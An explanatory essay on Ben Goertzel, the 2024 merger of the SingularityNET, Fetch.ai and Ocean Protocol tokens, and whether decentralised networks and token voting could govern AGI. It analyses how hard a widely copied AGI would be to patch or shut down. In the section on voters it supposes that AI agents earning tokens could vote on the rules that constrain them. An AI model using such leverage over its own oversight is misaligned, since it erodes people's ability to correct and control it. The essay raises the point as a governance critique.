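# Ben Goertzel on the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance and governing AGI through crypto networks

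## What is the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, and what was merged in 2024?

The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance is a group of cryptocurrency projects that work on artificial intelligence. SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol formed it in 2024, when they agreed to replace their three tokens with one. Their stated long-term aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can generalise beyond its training and programming about as well as people can, and then superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They want both to run on networks that no single company or government owns. The founders named the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as chief executive, and he is the Alliance's best-known advocate. People around the project use "ASI" for superintelligence, the Alliance and its planned token.

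### Goertzel before the Alliance

Goertzel trained as a mathematician and was trying to build general AI before the field had a name. He told Liron Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Doom Debates, that he got the idea in the early 1970s from a used copy of *The Prometheus Project*, by the physicist Gerald Feinberg. Feinberg expected machines smarter than people within a few decades, and proposed that the United Nations put computers all over the world so that people could vote on what to do with such technology. When the web arrived in the 1990s, long before he became interested in crypto, Goertzel became convinced that an AI should work like the internet, as nodes on many machines that coordinate without a central owner.

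In 2005 Goertzel published the book *Artificial General Intelligence*, which by his account popularized the term. The Alliance calls him the "Father of AGI" in its press releases. He heads the OpenCog Foundation, which develops open-source AGI software, and the AGI Society, which runs the field's annual conference. He was also chief scientist at Hanson Robotics, where he worked on the humanoid robot Sophia, according to DL News' *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*.

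Goertzel's current system is OpenCog Hyperon. In his 2026 essay *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he describes it as a combination of neural networks, probabilistic logic and evolutionary learning that work on one shared store of knowledge. He does not think it needs the giant data centres that today's language models use, and he plans to run it on machines spread around the world. SingularityNET, which he founded in 2017, is supposed to supply the network.

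### Blockchains, tokens and DAOs

A blockchain is a record of transactions copied across many computers. They all follow the same rules for adding entries, so no operator can rewrite the record alone. Some blockchains, such as Ethereum, also store small programs called smart contracts, which run the same way on every computer that holds a copy.

A token is a tradable unit on such a record. In the simplest case, a smart contract keeps a list of who owns how many tokens and updates it when an owner signs a transfer. Owners either hold the signing keys themselves, in a "wallet", or leave their tokens with an exchange, a company that runs a market and keeps its customers' tokens. In 2024, an exchange could convert its customers' tokens for them, while people with their own wallets had to do it themselves.

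People use tokens to pay for services on a network and sometimes to vote on its affairs, usually with votes weighted by how many tokens they hold. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a body whose rules and funds run at least partly through smart contracts and member votes. If the members of a DAO vote to pay a programmer 10,000 tokens, the contract can release the money without a treasurer. The Alliance is a hybrid, made up of foundations and companies whose ordinary managers put certain questions to a vote of token holders.

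### The three projects

SingularityNET runs a marketplace where developers offer AI services and customers pay to use them in tokens. *SingularityNET to merge crypto network with FETCH.ai and Ocean protocol* (2024), published in Mindplex, a magazine that SingularityNET funds, describes the project's token, AGIX, as a funding mechanism for decentralised AI. Goertzel explained to Shapira that SingularityNET pays developers from a stockpile of tokens it kept back when it first sold them to the public.

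Fetch.ai, whose token is FET, builds software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for their owners and deal with one another. A traveller's agent might look for a flight and book it with an airline's agent. The company also has its own blockchain. Its founder, Humayun Sheikh, was an early investor in the AI laboratory DeepMind.

Ocean Protocol, whose token is OCEAN, handles data. Its tools turn access to a dataset into a token, so the owner of a set of medical images, for example, can sell the right to use it. Bruce Pon and Trent McConaghy founded the project. McConaghy had earlier written AI software for chip designers.

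Fetch.ai was the largest of the three by market value. In the week of the announcement, Quartz put FET at $3.3 billion, AGIX at $1.7 billion and OCEAN at $856 million, after each had risen roughly 30% in seven days.

### How three tokens became one

The partners announced the plan on 27 March 2024. According to Fetch.ai's *Fetch.ai, Singularitynet and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024), the merger would use the existing FET token as its base. Fetch.ai would create about 1.48 billion more FET for the holders of AGIX and OCEAN, bringing the total supply to about 2.63 billion, and the token would then be renamed ASI.

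| Token | FET for each token | Allocation to its holders | Share of planned supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| FET | 1 | about 1,150 million | 44% |
| AGIX | 0.433350 | 867 million | 33% |
| OCEAN | 0.433226 | 611 million | 23% |

A holder of 1,000 AGIX would receive 433.35 FET (1,000 × 0.433350), and a holder of 1,000 OCEAN would receive 433.226 FET. Each share in the last column is the allocation divided by the total, assuming all holders convert.

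The partners promised that the rates would never change and that holders could convert at any time, even ten years later. A fixed rate ties the prices together. If AGIX traded well below 0.433 FET, traders could buy AGIX, convert it and sell the FET at a profit until the gap closed. The three tokens became one asset in financial terms as soon as traders believed the conversion would happen.

*Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024), the joint press release carried by ITWeb Africa, put the combined value at $7.6 billion at prices of 26 March 2024. That works out at about $2.89 per token, or roughly $1,250 for the 1,000 AGIX above. The $7.6 billion is a "fully diluted" value, meaning the price times every token that would ever exist, including those not yet in circulation. No buyer paid that amount, and the merger did not raise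 it for research. Quartz's three market values, which count only tokens in circulation, add up to about $5.9 billion. By the time of the Shapira interview in 2026, the comparable figure for the merged token was $541 million. Those two figures don't show how much of the fall was due to the merger.

### What stayed separate

Only the tokens merged. SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol remained separate legal entities, each with its own leadership, staff and treasury.

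Goertzel discussed this at length in *Ben Goertzel and Trent McConaghy on a Crypto Merger for AGI/ASI*, an interview on The Jim Rutt Show podcast in autumn 2024. A corporate merger would have put one management hierarchy in charge of all three teams. Goertzel wanted to avoid that and keep the agility of small organisations while gaining some of the weight of a large one. Rutt, who told listeners that he had long owned both AGIX and OCEAN, compared the arrangement to three companies that combine their stocks but nothing else. McConaghy preferred to compare it to one vertically integrated firm with independent business units, each responsible for its own profit and loss.

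Rutt's comparison is only partly helpful, because shareholders normally own the company and can replace its directors. The merger terms gave FET holders no such control over the three foundations, so the projects were tied together by the price of their shared token.

The Alliance set up a governing council, announced with Sheikh as chairman, Goertzel as chief executive, and Pon and McConaghy representing Ocean Protocol. ASI Alliance's *Leadership and Governance* gives the council the vague task of monitoring and guiding the merged network. Fetch.ai's announcement made the council look even weaker, because each foundation was "free to do as they like" and members could leave at any time, as Ocean Protocol did in October 2025.

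### The reasons they gave

In the joint press release, Goertzel argued for the merger on the grounds that AGI and superintelligence must not be "owned and controlled by any particular party with their own biased interests", and that the three projects would have more power to take on Big Tech together. Sheikh spoke of bypassing "traditional gatekeepers". Pon called the token the glue that would give everyone common incentives.

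The two founders were more practical when they spoke with Rutt. McConaghy first argued that a bigger token ranks higher in the market listings, trades more easily and is more likely to be included in investment funds. He treated those gains as the baseline and joint technical work as a bonus. He also argued that the big AI companies get ahead because they are big, and that a common token would let smaller projects pool their strength to cover everything from computing hardware to finished applications.

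Goertzel's main addition was about incentives. He and McConaghy had talked for years about working together, but little came of it because each was busy with his own project. He thought a common token would give them a reason to make the time. He has a point, since each foundation's treasury would now rise or fall with the success of the others. But the incentive is diluted. If a foundation holds 5% of all tokens and spends a year on work that makes the whole supply more valuable, it bears the full cost of that work and receives 5% of the gain.

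Goertzel credited Sheikh with pushing the merger through and admitted that he himself had put it off for years because it looked like a great nuisance. He said the next year or two would show whether it made the projects move faster.

Goertzel seems to have written very little about the merger himself. In 2024 he published four posts in his Substack newsletter, *Eurykosmotron*: one on "provably safe" AGI, two on OpenAI's o1 model and one on a technical component for AGI reasoning. None is about the merger. His reasons for it are therefore recorded mostly in interviews and press releases. The interviews are probably the better guide, because communications staff often draft the quotations in press releases.

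### From announcement to July 2024, and after

Voting opened on 2 April 2024. On 16 April, Fetch.ai's *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024) reported that the merger had passed. It named only the Fetch.ai and SingularityNET communities as having voted, although under the March plan, all three communities were to receive a proposal.

The token conversion was postponed and then split into phases. *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Finalize June 13 Merger* (2024), dated 29 May, scheduled the renaming of FET for 11 June and the rest for 13 June. On 11 June the partners postponed everything to 15 July. *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Announces Revised Timeline for Token Merger* (2024) attributed the delay to the need to accommodate exchanges and validators, the operators whose computers confirm a blockchain's transactions. The partners said they expected no further delays. Nine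 days later, *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Update on ASI Token Merger* (2024) changed the plan so that AGIX and OCEAN would merge into FET from 1 July, and the change of name to ASI would wait for a later phase without a date.

That first phase began on time. *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Unveil Token with Migration dApp Tools Now Live* (2024) reports that on 1 July the conversion site opened and exchanges started to remove AGIX and OCEAN from trading.

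CUDOS joined as the fourth member in the autumn. It provides cloud computing on machines from many independent suppliers, which filled a gap in the Alliance's services. The Defiant's *AI-Focused ASI Alliance Aims To Onboard Cudos As Fourth Member* gave the exchange rate as about 118.3 CUDOS for one FET after a 5% fee, and the total supply as about 2.72 billion. The Alliance confirmed the new member after a vote, on 27 September 2024, in ASI Alliance's *CUDOS Accepted into Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Following Community Vote* (2024). On 23 October, Fetch.ai asked its token holders to approve the software upgrade needed to complete the conversion.

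The ticker, the short code under which a token trades, never changed from FET to ASI. Goertzel told Rutt in 2024 that it would change before too long. He said the code was easy to alter, but the big exchanges had futures contracts running under the name FET and would have to stop and restart them. He more or less acknowledged that a project meant to free AI from central gatekeepers was itself waiting on central gatekeepers. Datawallet's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI)* (2026) found the change still incomplete in mid-2026. On 4 December 2026, the exchange Bybit listed a new futures contract on the Alliance's token, again as FET, according to EconoTimes' *Bybit Lists FETUSDT Perpetual With Leverage Available Up to 75x* (2026).

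The old tokens also survived the merger. AGIX still had a market price in September 2026, more than two years after exchanges began to drop it. That month, a thief broke into the Alliance's bridges, the software that moves tokens between blockchains. Toon (2026), in *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET*, reported that the thief took 8.7 million FET and created 900 million counterfeit AGIX. The thief sold some of the counterfeits.

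## Why does Goertzel want AGI on a decentralised network, and would that make it safer?

Goertzel wants AGI on a decentralised network because he does not trust any company or government to control it alone. He told the crypto news site Cointelegraph, in an interview apparently from 2025, that he came to believe in decentralised AI between 1993 and 1995. Digital Money Box republished the interview as *‘In ‘93, it became clear to me AI should be decentralized’*. He wrote his first decentralised AI code soon afterwards, in a test version of the programming language Java, and founded an AI company in New York in 1997. The internet had no dominant owners then, and he did not foresee that Google, Facebook and Tencent would move so much of it into their own data centres.

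He and his friends also considered decentralised money in the 1990s, but gave up on it because they thought transactions would be too slow and expensive. By the time he founded SingularityNET in 2017, Bitcoin had shown that people would use such money anyway. He could use a token to pay strangers for running AI on their own machines, without a company acting as intermediary.

Put together from his articles and interviews, his case has five premises:

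1. Control of AGI by one company or state is dangerous. Goertzel wrote this in *The crusade against the oligopolies*, an undated article for the newspaper City AM that seems to predate the Alliance. The 2024 merger press release quotes him to the same effect.
2. No group can be trusted as the right hands for AGI. The fullest version is in a Substack post of 14 September 2026, Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*.
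3. Spreading the hardware, software and models over many parties prevents capture. He described how this would work on The Jim Rutt Show in 2024.
4. AGI that many people help to shape is more likely to develop well alongside humanity. This is also from the City AM article.
5. A decentralised network can host AGI good enough that people will choose it. He argued this with Rutt in 2024.

### Why not a trusted company, or the government?

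In the City AM article, Goertzel borrows an argument from Per Molander's book *The Anatomy of Inequality* to explain why a few companies dominate AI. Suppose a bet costs 100 and returns 250 half the time, for an average profit of 25. Someone with 1,000 can take it repeatedly, but someone with 100 has an even chance of losing everything on the first try and might sensibly refuse. A small early advantage therefore grows, even if nobody cheats. Goertzel thinks Big Tech's lead in AI grew this way, and that the only way to beat it is to change the rules, with new kinds of money and new networks.

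However, Molander's mechanism works in any currency. Goertzel notes in his article that a few technically inferior cryptocurrencies, controlled by fairly few parties, have captured most of the cryptocurrency market's value. The same compounding can begin again in a new currency, and it can also carry over into decisions wherever votes depend on tokens.

Many people who share his fear of corporate control want the state to intervene. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the US government take a 50% stake in AI companies. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that this would give the government major control over the companies and a motive never to let them fail.

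Goertzel also has a more fundamental objection to government ownership, which is that nations can themselves go bad. He makes this argument in a September post responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had called on the leading AI companies to slow down. In the post, Goertzel describes every mind as balancing two drives: individuation, which maintains its boundaries and identity, and self-transcendence, which pushes it beyond what it has been. Too much individuation makes the boundaries rigid and confining, while too much self-transcendence leads to grandiosity. He thinks evil arises when either drive leaves its workable range, usually because the system is struggling with others over limited resources. This can happen to a person, a company, a nation or a collective of people and AIs, and Goertzel says it has happened to him more than once. He concludes that getting AGI into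 "the right hands" is the wrong goal.

He calls the theory somewhat eccentric, but the premise requires only that power and competition can corrupt people who mean well. But this doesn't make everyone equally unfit to control AGI. Courts, elections and outside audits exist because nobody is fully trustworthy, and some institutions are subject to more of these checks than others. The theory also applies to the Alliance, a collective of people and AIs that competes with much richer companies for users and money.

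The writer Scott Alexander defends something close to the "right hands" view. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes Alexander's "Plan C" in *Contra Scott on SURA*, an essay of 28 November 2026. Under this plan, the AI companies that care most about safety race ahead, use their lead to make a powerful system safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. If one developer is much more careful than the rest, and its lead is long enough to matter, giving everyone the technology loses that advantage. Goertzel's argument therefore depends on nobody being able to identify that developer, or on it being unlikely to stay careful.

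### Can a network prevent capture and still be stopped?

On SingularityNET and Fetch.ai, developers can put an AI service on any machine without asking permission. Users send requests to the network, and services offer to handle them. Goertzel plans to run many copies of OpenCog Hyperon this way, on machines that belong to different people in different countries. A government that raided one host, or a company that bought one, would get only one copy.

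Decentralisation protects the software from corporate control better than it protects the hardware. Anyone, including Google, can copy open-source code, and whoever owns the most machines can run the most copies. Goertzel cites Linux, the free operating system, as a precedent for beating corporate control. Linux did succeed, but the biggest cloud companies now use it to run the data centres they own.

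The Alliance's own hosting has also become more centralised. Goertzel told The Jim Rutt Show that most AI developers did not know how to run their own cloud servers, so SingularityNET and Fetch.ai were buying machines to do it for them. He admitted this was centralised in a way, but said the service was optional and anyone could set up a competing server farm. By the time of the Cointelegraph interview, SingularityNET had put $53 million into a modular supercomputer.

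A company that finds a dangerous flaw in its model can replace the model on its own servers for every customer. If Goertzel's network becomes as dispersed as he hopes, each host would have to install the fix, and a host who profits from the flaw could refuse. If a copy in one country defrauds people in another, the victims would have to work out whether to pursue the host, the programmers or the person who gave the instruction. Goertzel told Rutt in 2024 that regulation would look different because no single company would be responsible for the AGI, which he presented as an advantage. Courts could still reach individual hosts and the foundations, but liability would be much harder to enforce.

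Other writers have raised this problem about open AI in general, without addressing Goertzel. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether governments could even implement a ban on open-weight models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and once people have downloaded them, the developer cannot take them back. In *AI #197*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) warns that some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead.

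Mowshowitz wrote this when eight technology companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, were joining the US government in urging a rapid switch to quantum-resistant cryptography. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its own closed model can hold the model back while others repair their defences. Nobody could do that on a network where every host has a full copy. But holding a model back would also give one company a power over everyone else's security that outsiders could not check, which illustrates Goertzel's first premise.

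Goertzel partly answers the safety objection in the City AM article, where he concedes that decentralisation is not good in itself and can work better or worse than the alternative. He also says it allows for central hubs, provided none of them is locked in. A Hyperon network could therefore have an emergency committee with the power to shut it down. That would answer the objection, but the committee would have to be trusted with that power, and his second premise is that no such trustworthy group exists. He could make its members replaceable, or require many of them to agree, and the network's safety would depend on those details.

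His replies to people who fear extinction are less helpful here. In the September post he called Eliezer Yudkowsky's thesis in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "extremely incorrect", while granting that the risks are real and that developers are not careful enough. A day later, in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) wrote about Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic over the danger. He accepted that Coxon's fear was heartfelt, but argued that an organised movement had helped to stage the publicity. Even if he is right, that has no bearing on whether anyone could switch off a dangerous AGI.

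### Would wide participation give AGI good values?

Goertzel wrote in City AM that by far the best bet for AGI that evolves cooperatively with humanity is to have a vast network of people control it "in a democratic and intensely participatory way". People could take part by supplying data, building services, using the system or voting on its rules.

A decentralised network affects whose preferences reach the system, but not what it learns from them. If a million people rate an AI's answers, training on those ratings could produce a system that is honest or one that tells people what they like to hear. Both might score well, and adding another million raters wouldn't distinguish them. The developers still have to choose what to reward and find out what the system has learned.

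The participants may also be unrepresentative of humanity. In 2024 Trent McConaghy of Ocean Protocol told The Jim Rutt Show that Predictoor, its service for crowdsourced forecasts, handled about $100 million a month. Its main use was predicting whether cryptocurrencies would rise or fall over the next few minutes, so an AGI that grew out of that activity would learn disproportionately about traders.

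McConaghy argued that incentives were decentralised technology's great strength. Bitcoin began with code from one person or a small team and grew into an enormous computing network because it paid people to join. Rutt doubted that payment was enough. He had worked on evolutionary computing on and off for almost 30 years and still found it very hard to understand how complex behaviour emerges from simple parts. He suggested that incentives alone might produce something like ants swarming over spilled sugar. Goertzel answered that modern neural networks show you can make something work without truly understanding it. That's a fair reply about capability, but it is a bad sign for safety, because people who don't understand how a network produces its behaviour can't predict what values will emerge from it.

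He gave Rutt a better argument for expecting a friendly superintelligence. If it grows out of a roughly human-like AGI, it has a clearer route to empathy with people than a completely alien system. This may be true, but it is an argument about how to design the mind. It doesn't favour a decentralised network, because a company could build the same design in its own data centre and the network could just as easily host an alien mind.

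### Would people choose it?

Rutt disclosed that he owned AGIX and OCEAN, which gave him a financial reason to favour the project and makes his doubts more convincing. He had heard pitches for many distributed versions of the web and social media, and expected them to fail because they were slow, had too much overhead and made searching difficult.

Large AI models usually run on many chips that constantly exchange data, so slow connections between machines delay their work. Moving 10 gigabytes takes about 0.2 seconds over a data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second, but more than 13 minutes over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. A decentralised network can avoid some of this delay by giving each machine a self-contained job, but not every task can be divided that way.

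Goertzel conceded most of Rutt's point. He said decentralised infrastructure was less efficient and harder to use at the time, and created regulatory trouble for large businesses. He added that crypto networks had little use outside finance. Some music and sound applications on SingularityNET had hundreds of thousands of users, but none led its field, and he saw no strong reason for ordinary customers to prefer a decentralised service.

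Goertzel's answer was that if SingularityNET released an early AGI much cleverer than GPT-5 or GPT-6, people would use it wherever it ran, as long as the network didn't make it harder to use. Rutt agreed that users don't care about hosting if the product is better value, but thought the Alliance would have to release such a product before the big companies did. On this account, decentralisation is a handicap in attracting users, and Hyperon has to be good enough to overcome it.

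In autumn 2024, Goertzel expected human-level AGI in three to six years (between late 2027 and 2030) and said his own project might get there in two. He added that Hyperon had mostly kept to its schedule, and he hoped its mix of methods would let it learn from less data than neural networks need on their own. In the Cointelegraph interview, he shortened the forecast to one to three years.

The two years have passed, and Hyperon has not produced AGI. In his 2026 essay on avoiding AGI catastrophe, Goertzel still treats running AGI across the world's machines as a plan.

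The leading laboratories have moved much faster. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society, which Goertzel heads, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither had specified a definition or test. It also reported that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between steps. In ARC-AGI-3, an AI has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions.

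Those scores matter for Goertzel's argument because he defines AGI by the ability to generalise. In 2024 he told Rutt that OpenAI's o1 model fell short because it programmed very badly in an obscure language. ARC-AGI-3 tests for a similar weakness, which the best models have largely overcome on that test. One test doesn't prove that Astra is AGI, but Hyperon now faces much stronger competition than it did in 2024. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thought that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

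Hyperon might still make a difference if another AGI comes first, but only if superintelligence is slow to follow. Goertzel told Rutt that if superintelligence follows AGI within weeks, the first AGI will become the first superintelligence. If it takes two years, he said, other AGIs will have time to appear, and superintelligence will come out of their competition and cooperation.

### Buterin's alternative

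Buterin also opposes concentrated control, but his proposals don't require a decentralised project to win the race. In his essay, he objects to Plan C mainly on moral grounds. He thinks people should act in ways that would still work if everyone did the same. Plan C fails that test because every laboratory can tell itself that it is the good one, and several laboratories following the plan would end up racing one another. Goertzel reaches a similar conclusion from his theory of how minds go wrong.

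The two men differ more on what to do. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin wants to spread defensive AI tools widely, so that no organisation has a decisive advantage. He also suggests physically splitting a model's weights between jurisdictions. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) includes cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight among his proposals.

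Splitting the weights, as in Buterin's version, is nearly the reverse of Goertzel's design, although both count as decentralised AI. If a model needs all its parts to run, any country that holds one can stop it by withdrawing, whereas a model with complete copies on a hundred hosts still runs after ninety-nine withdraw. Splitting makes a dangerous system easier to stop, but it also lets a single hostile government switch off a useful one. Buterin's position still partly allows copies that nobody can recall, because he sympathises with laboratories that publish their weights, and a model that thousands of people have already downloaded can't be split up.

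## Does voting with tokens give the public democratic control?

Goertzel wants a vast network of people to control AGI, which would require a way for them to make decisions together and have the AI follow them. The Alliance has used token voting, in which people who hold more tokens have more voting power. Goertzel went further in a talk at the open-source conference SCaLE 23x, calling for "on-chain governance of key system upgrades", according to the abstract in Lifeboat Foundation's *The Path to Robust deAGI*. Under this system, a blockchain would record the votes and help to carry them out.

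Voting with tokens would give the public democratic control of AGI only if the people who hold or earn tokens resembled the public and their votes affected the AI itself, and both conditions are doubtful.

### How a proposal becomes a change

The best-documented votes took place on Fetch.ai's blockchain. Someone who wants a vote there writes a proposal and puts down a deposit. For the first merger vote in April 2024, the deposit was 2,048 FET, according to Valopers' *ASI-01* (2024), a public record of the vote. That was about $5,900 at the price in the merger announcement. Holders can vote only with tokens they have staked, meaning locked up as security with the validators who run the chain. In the April vote, they had five days to choose yes, no, veto or abstain, and the proposal needed 40% turnout to pass.

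The proposal covered renaming FET, replacing the token's contracts on two other blockchains and enlarging the supply, as FXStreet (2024) reported. It was a text proposal, which is a statement of intent, so people still had to make these changes after it passed. Holders approved the new name with 99.81% of the vote, but the token still trades as FET.

The CUDOS merger shows the later stages. Fetch.ai's holders voted on the plan in September 2024 as Proposal 31. Programmers then wrote the software to carry it out, and holders voted again in October, on Proposal 33. According to Polkachu's *Prop 33*, the network would switch to the new version at block 18,938,999. In *Finalizing the Integration of CUDOS into Fetch.ai's Mainnet and the ASI Alliance* (2024), Fetch.ai told validators to upgrade their machines at that block or lose sync with the network. Fetch.ai's chain can't add blocks without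 validators who hold more than two-thirds of the stake, so validators with a third of the stake could stall an upgrade that everyone else wanted.

The Alliance's council and foundations could block changes that token holders wanted. According to *Three-Body Problem* (2024), a study of the plan by the law firm Mayer Brown, adding a project, enlarging the token supply or amending the council's constitution required the approval of two-thirds of the council and a majority of token holders. Since the council was to have four members, any two could stop such a proposal. Token holders voted on other questions only if the council chose to ask them. Even after both votes, a decision was not binding until all three foundations ratified it. Mayer Brown pointed out that neither the council nor the foundations had a fiduciary duty to token holders, which is a legal duty to act in their interest. Holders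 would therefore have had little to rely on in court if a foundation ignored a vote they had won.

Some DAOs skip several of these stages by letting a smart contract carry out the result. One example comes from the Ethereum Name Service, which sells readable names for blockchain addresses. In 2024 a member known as avsa.eth proposed an "executable" payment from its treasury in *Term 5 Q4, Collective Working Group Funding Proposal*. Voters rejected it. If it had passed, the contract would have sent one working group 354,000 digital dollars without anyone's further permission. But the money would have gone to a wallet controlled jointly by several keyholders, who would have decided what to do with it.

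### What the Alliance has voted on

| Question | Who could vote | Rule | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename FET and enlarge its supply (2–7 April 2024) | Holders of staked FET | Majority, 40% quorum | 44.81% | 99.81% yes |
| Merge AGIX into it (8–13 April 2024) | Holders of staked FET | Majority, 40% quorum | 43.79% | 99.55% yes |
| Merge OCEAN into it (8–13 April 2024) | Holders of staked FET | Majority, 40% quorum | 43.74% | 99.75% yes |
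| Join the merger (April 2024) | AGIX holders on Ethereum and Cardano | Supermajority | Not given | Approved |
| Admit CUDOS (19–24 September 2024) | FET holders, except those with tokens on exchanges or in trading pools; holders of staked CUDOS | Council and holders, under the 2024 plan | Not given | Over 96% yes |
| Admit PAAL (planned for 18–23 November 2024) | FET holders, with the same exceptions | Same plan | No vote | Withdrawn on 13 November |

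The second and third rows come from Valopers' *ASI-02* (2024) and *ASI-03* (2024). For the other results, CoinGape's *SingularityNET (AGIX) Holders Endorses ASI Alliance* reports a "significant majority" of AGIX holders without a number, and CUDOS's *Main Merger Events* gives the 96% without a turnout.

The turnout figures measure tokens rather than people. Voters used about 247.5 million FET in the first vote. If that was 44.81% of the eligible tokens, about 552 million were eligible, less than half of all FET. The tokens voted in favor made up roughly 21% of all FET and could have belonged to thousands of people or a few dozen. On chains built with the same software as Fetch.ai's, a validator's vote also counts for anyone who has staked with it and doesn't vote themselves. So the share of holders who made a choice may have been far below 44%.

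The quorum also gave opponents an odd incentive not to vote. The OCEAN proposal cleared it by about 21 million FET, under 2% of all FET. If yes voters with that many tokens had changed their minds, they could have defeated the proposal by not voting, whereas no votes would have counted toward the quorum and let the proposal pass.

For the CUDOS vote, ASI Alliance's *ASI Governance Proposal* (2024) excluded anyone whose tokens were on an exchange. This had a practical reason, since only the exchange could sign a vote, but it probably shut out many casual holders, who are the closest thing the Alliance has to a general public.

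OCEAN holders did not vote on the merger. Ocean Protocol said they didn't need to because it had given up control of the token's supply. Its foundation had indeed renounced control of the OCEAN contract in mid-2023, according to Ocean Protocol's *The Ocean Token*. The merger created new FET and left the old contract alone. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reports that conversion was voluntary and unconverted OCEAN remained valid. So no vote was technically necessary, but Ocean could have asked its holders what they wanted and chose not to. The foundation's decision affected even people who never converted, because exchanges began to drop OCEAN in July 2024.

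The PAAL proposal never reached a vote, but it is the best example of token holders getting their way. PAAL makes AI chatbots for cryptocurrency communities. ASI Alliance's *ASI Governance Proposal* (2024) of 12 November would have charged PAAL holders a 5% fee and made them wait 180 days for their converted tokens. The price of PAAL fell 65% after the announcement, FullyCrypto reported, and angry holders said they would vote no. The project withdrew on 13 November, calling a vote unnecessary. Selling and complaining worked because the people running a project care about its token's price, but these tactics would be much less use against an AGI developer who no longer needed the holders' money.

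None of these votes was about an AI system. ASI Alliance's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance*, an index of the group's documents from 2026, lists only two governance proposals, those for CUDOS and PAAL, and both are about admitting another token.

### Who the voters are

Suppose one person holds 10,000 tokens and 9,999 other people hold one each. With one vote per token, the large holder can outvote everyone else combined, 10,000 to 9,999.

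Quadratic voting is meant to correct this by giving each holder votes equal to the square root of their tokens. The large holder now has √10,000 = 100 votes and the others still have 9,999, so the majority wins. But a blockchain counts votes by wallet, and one person can open as many wallets as they like. If the large holder puts 100 tokens in each of 100 wallets, each wallet has 10 votes, for a total of 1,000. With one token in each of 10,000 wallets, the total is 10,000 votes and the large holder wins again. In general, T tokens spread evenly over n wallets give √(nT) votes, so quadratic voting limits only people who don't split their holdings.

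It therefore needs proof of personhood, a way to check that each voter is a real person who votes only once. The check could use identity documents, biometric scans or people vouching for one another. All of these methods reduce voters' privacy, and someone has to run the check and decide who passes. A rich holder could also pay 100 real people to hold tokens and vote as told, and they would all pass the check.

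The problem is worse on a network of AI agents. Agents on SingularityNET and Fetch.ai can pay one another, so they can hold tokens. Under plain token voting, an AI that earned enough of them could vote on the rules meant to constrain it.

Nathan Schneider, who studies cooperatives and online communities, argues in his essay *Web3 Is the Opportunity We Have Had All Along* that crypto governance in practice is too often "plutocracy" or "technocracy". Venture capitalists hold large stakes in important DAOs and can dominate their decisions. He also worries that systems built around financial incentives leave little room for people to discuss the common good.

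Schneider thinks blockchains make shared ownership easier, and that DAOs have put into practice voting methods that governments have used only for advice, if at all. But he objects that none of this makes a system democratic unless its designers work at it, and that people could have built democratic online institutions without blockchains. I find this hard to reconcile with Goertzel's picture of a network that is democratic mainly because it is open.

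Evidence on the concentration of DAO voting has not kept up with the field. The research Schneider cites on investors' dominance dates from 2018 to 2021. Single votes can't show what is typical now, but they can show how low turnout can go. IOTA's *VOTE RESULTS ANNOUNCEMENT* reports that a proposal for spending the blockchain network's community fund passed with 84.53% in favour on a turnout of 7.26%, so holders of about 6% of the eligible tokens decided the matter.

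Delegation is one answer to low turnout. Holders who don't have time to study proposals can lend their votes to a representative and take them back later. On the Cardano blockchain in 2026, representatives rejected the Cardano Foundation's request for 7.8 million ADA, the chain's token, for a conference in Singapore. The request won 65.21% of the stake but needed two-thirds, according to The Defiant's *Cardano Community Votes Down 7.8M ADA Summit Budget*. The foundation then confirmed that the conference would not take place, ForkLog reported. Delegates can therefore reject a request from a powerful insider. But their voting power still comes from tokens, so delegation gives large holders better-informed representatives without reducing their dominance.

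Reputation weighting gives people votes based on what they have done, not on their wealth. Schneider suggests reserving governance rights for the workers who build a system's value, or for people whose contributions others appreciate most. He also mentions "soulbound" credentials, which stay with one person and can't be sold. Reputation weighting would suit an open-source project like OpenCog Hyperon, where the programmers know who has done good work. It is less suitable for governing AGI, because most of the people an AGI would affect will never contribute to it.

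### What a vote can reach

Even a perfectly fair vote controls only what the blockchain controls. A treasury is the easiest thing to control this way, because a smart contract can hold the money and block its release, and a token's supply is similar. But an AI model's weights are files on somebody's servers, its training depends on engineers and hardware, and whoever runs the servers decides which version customers get.

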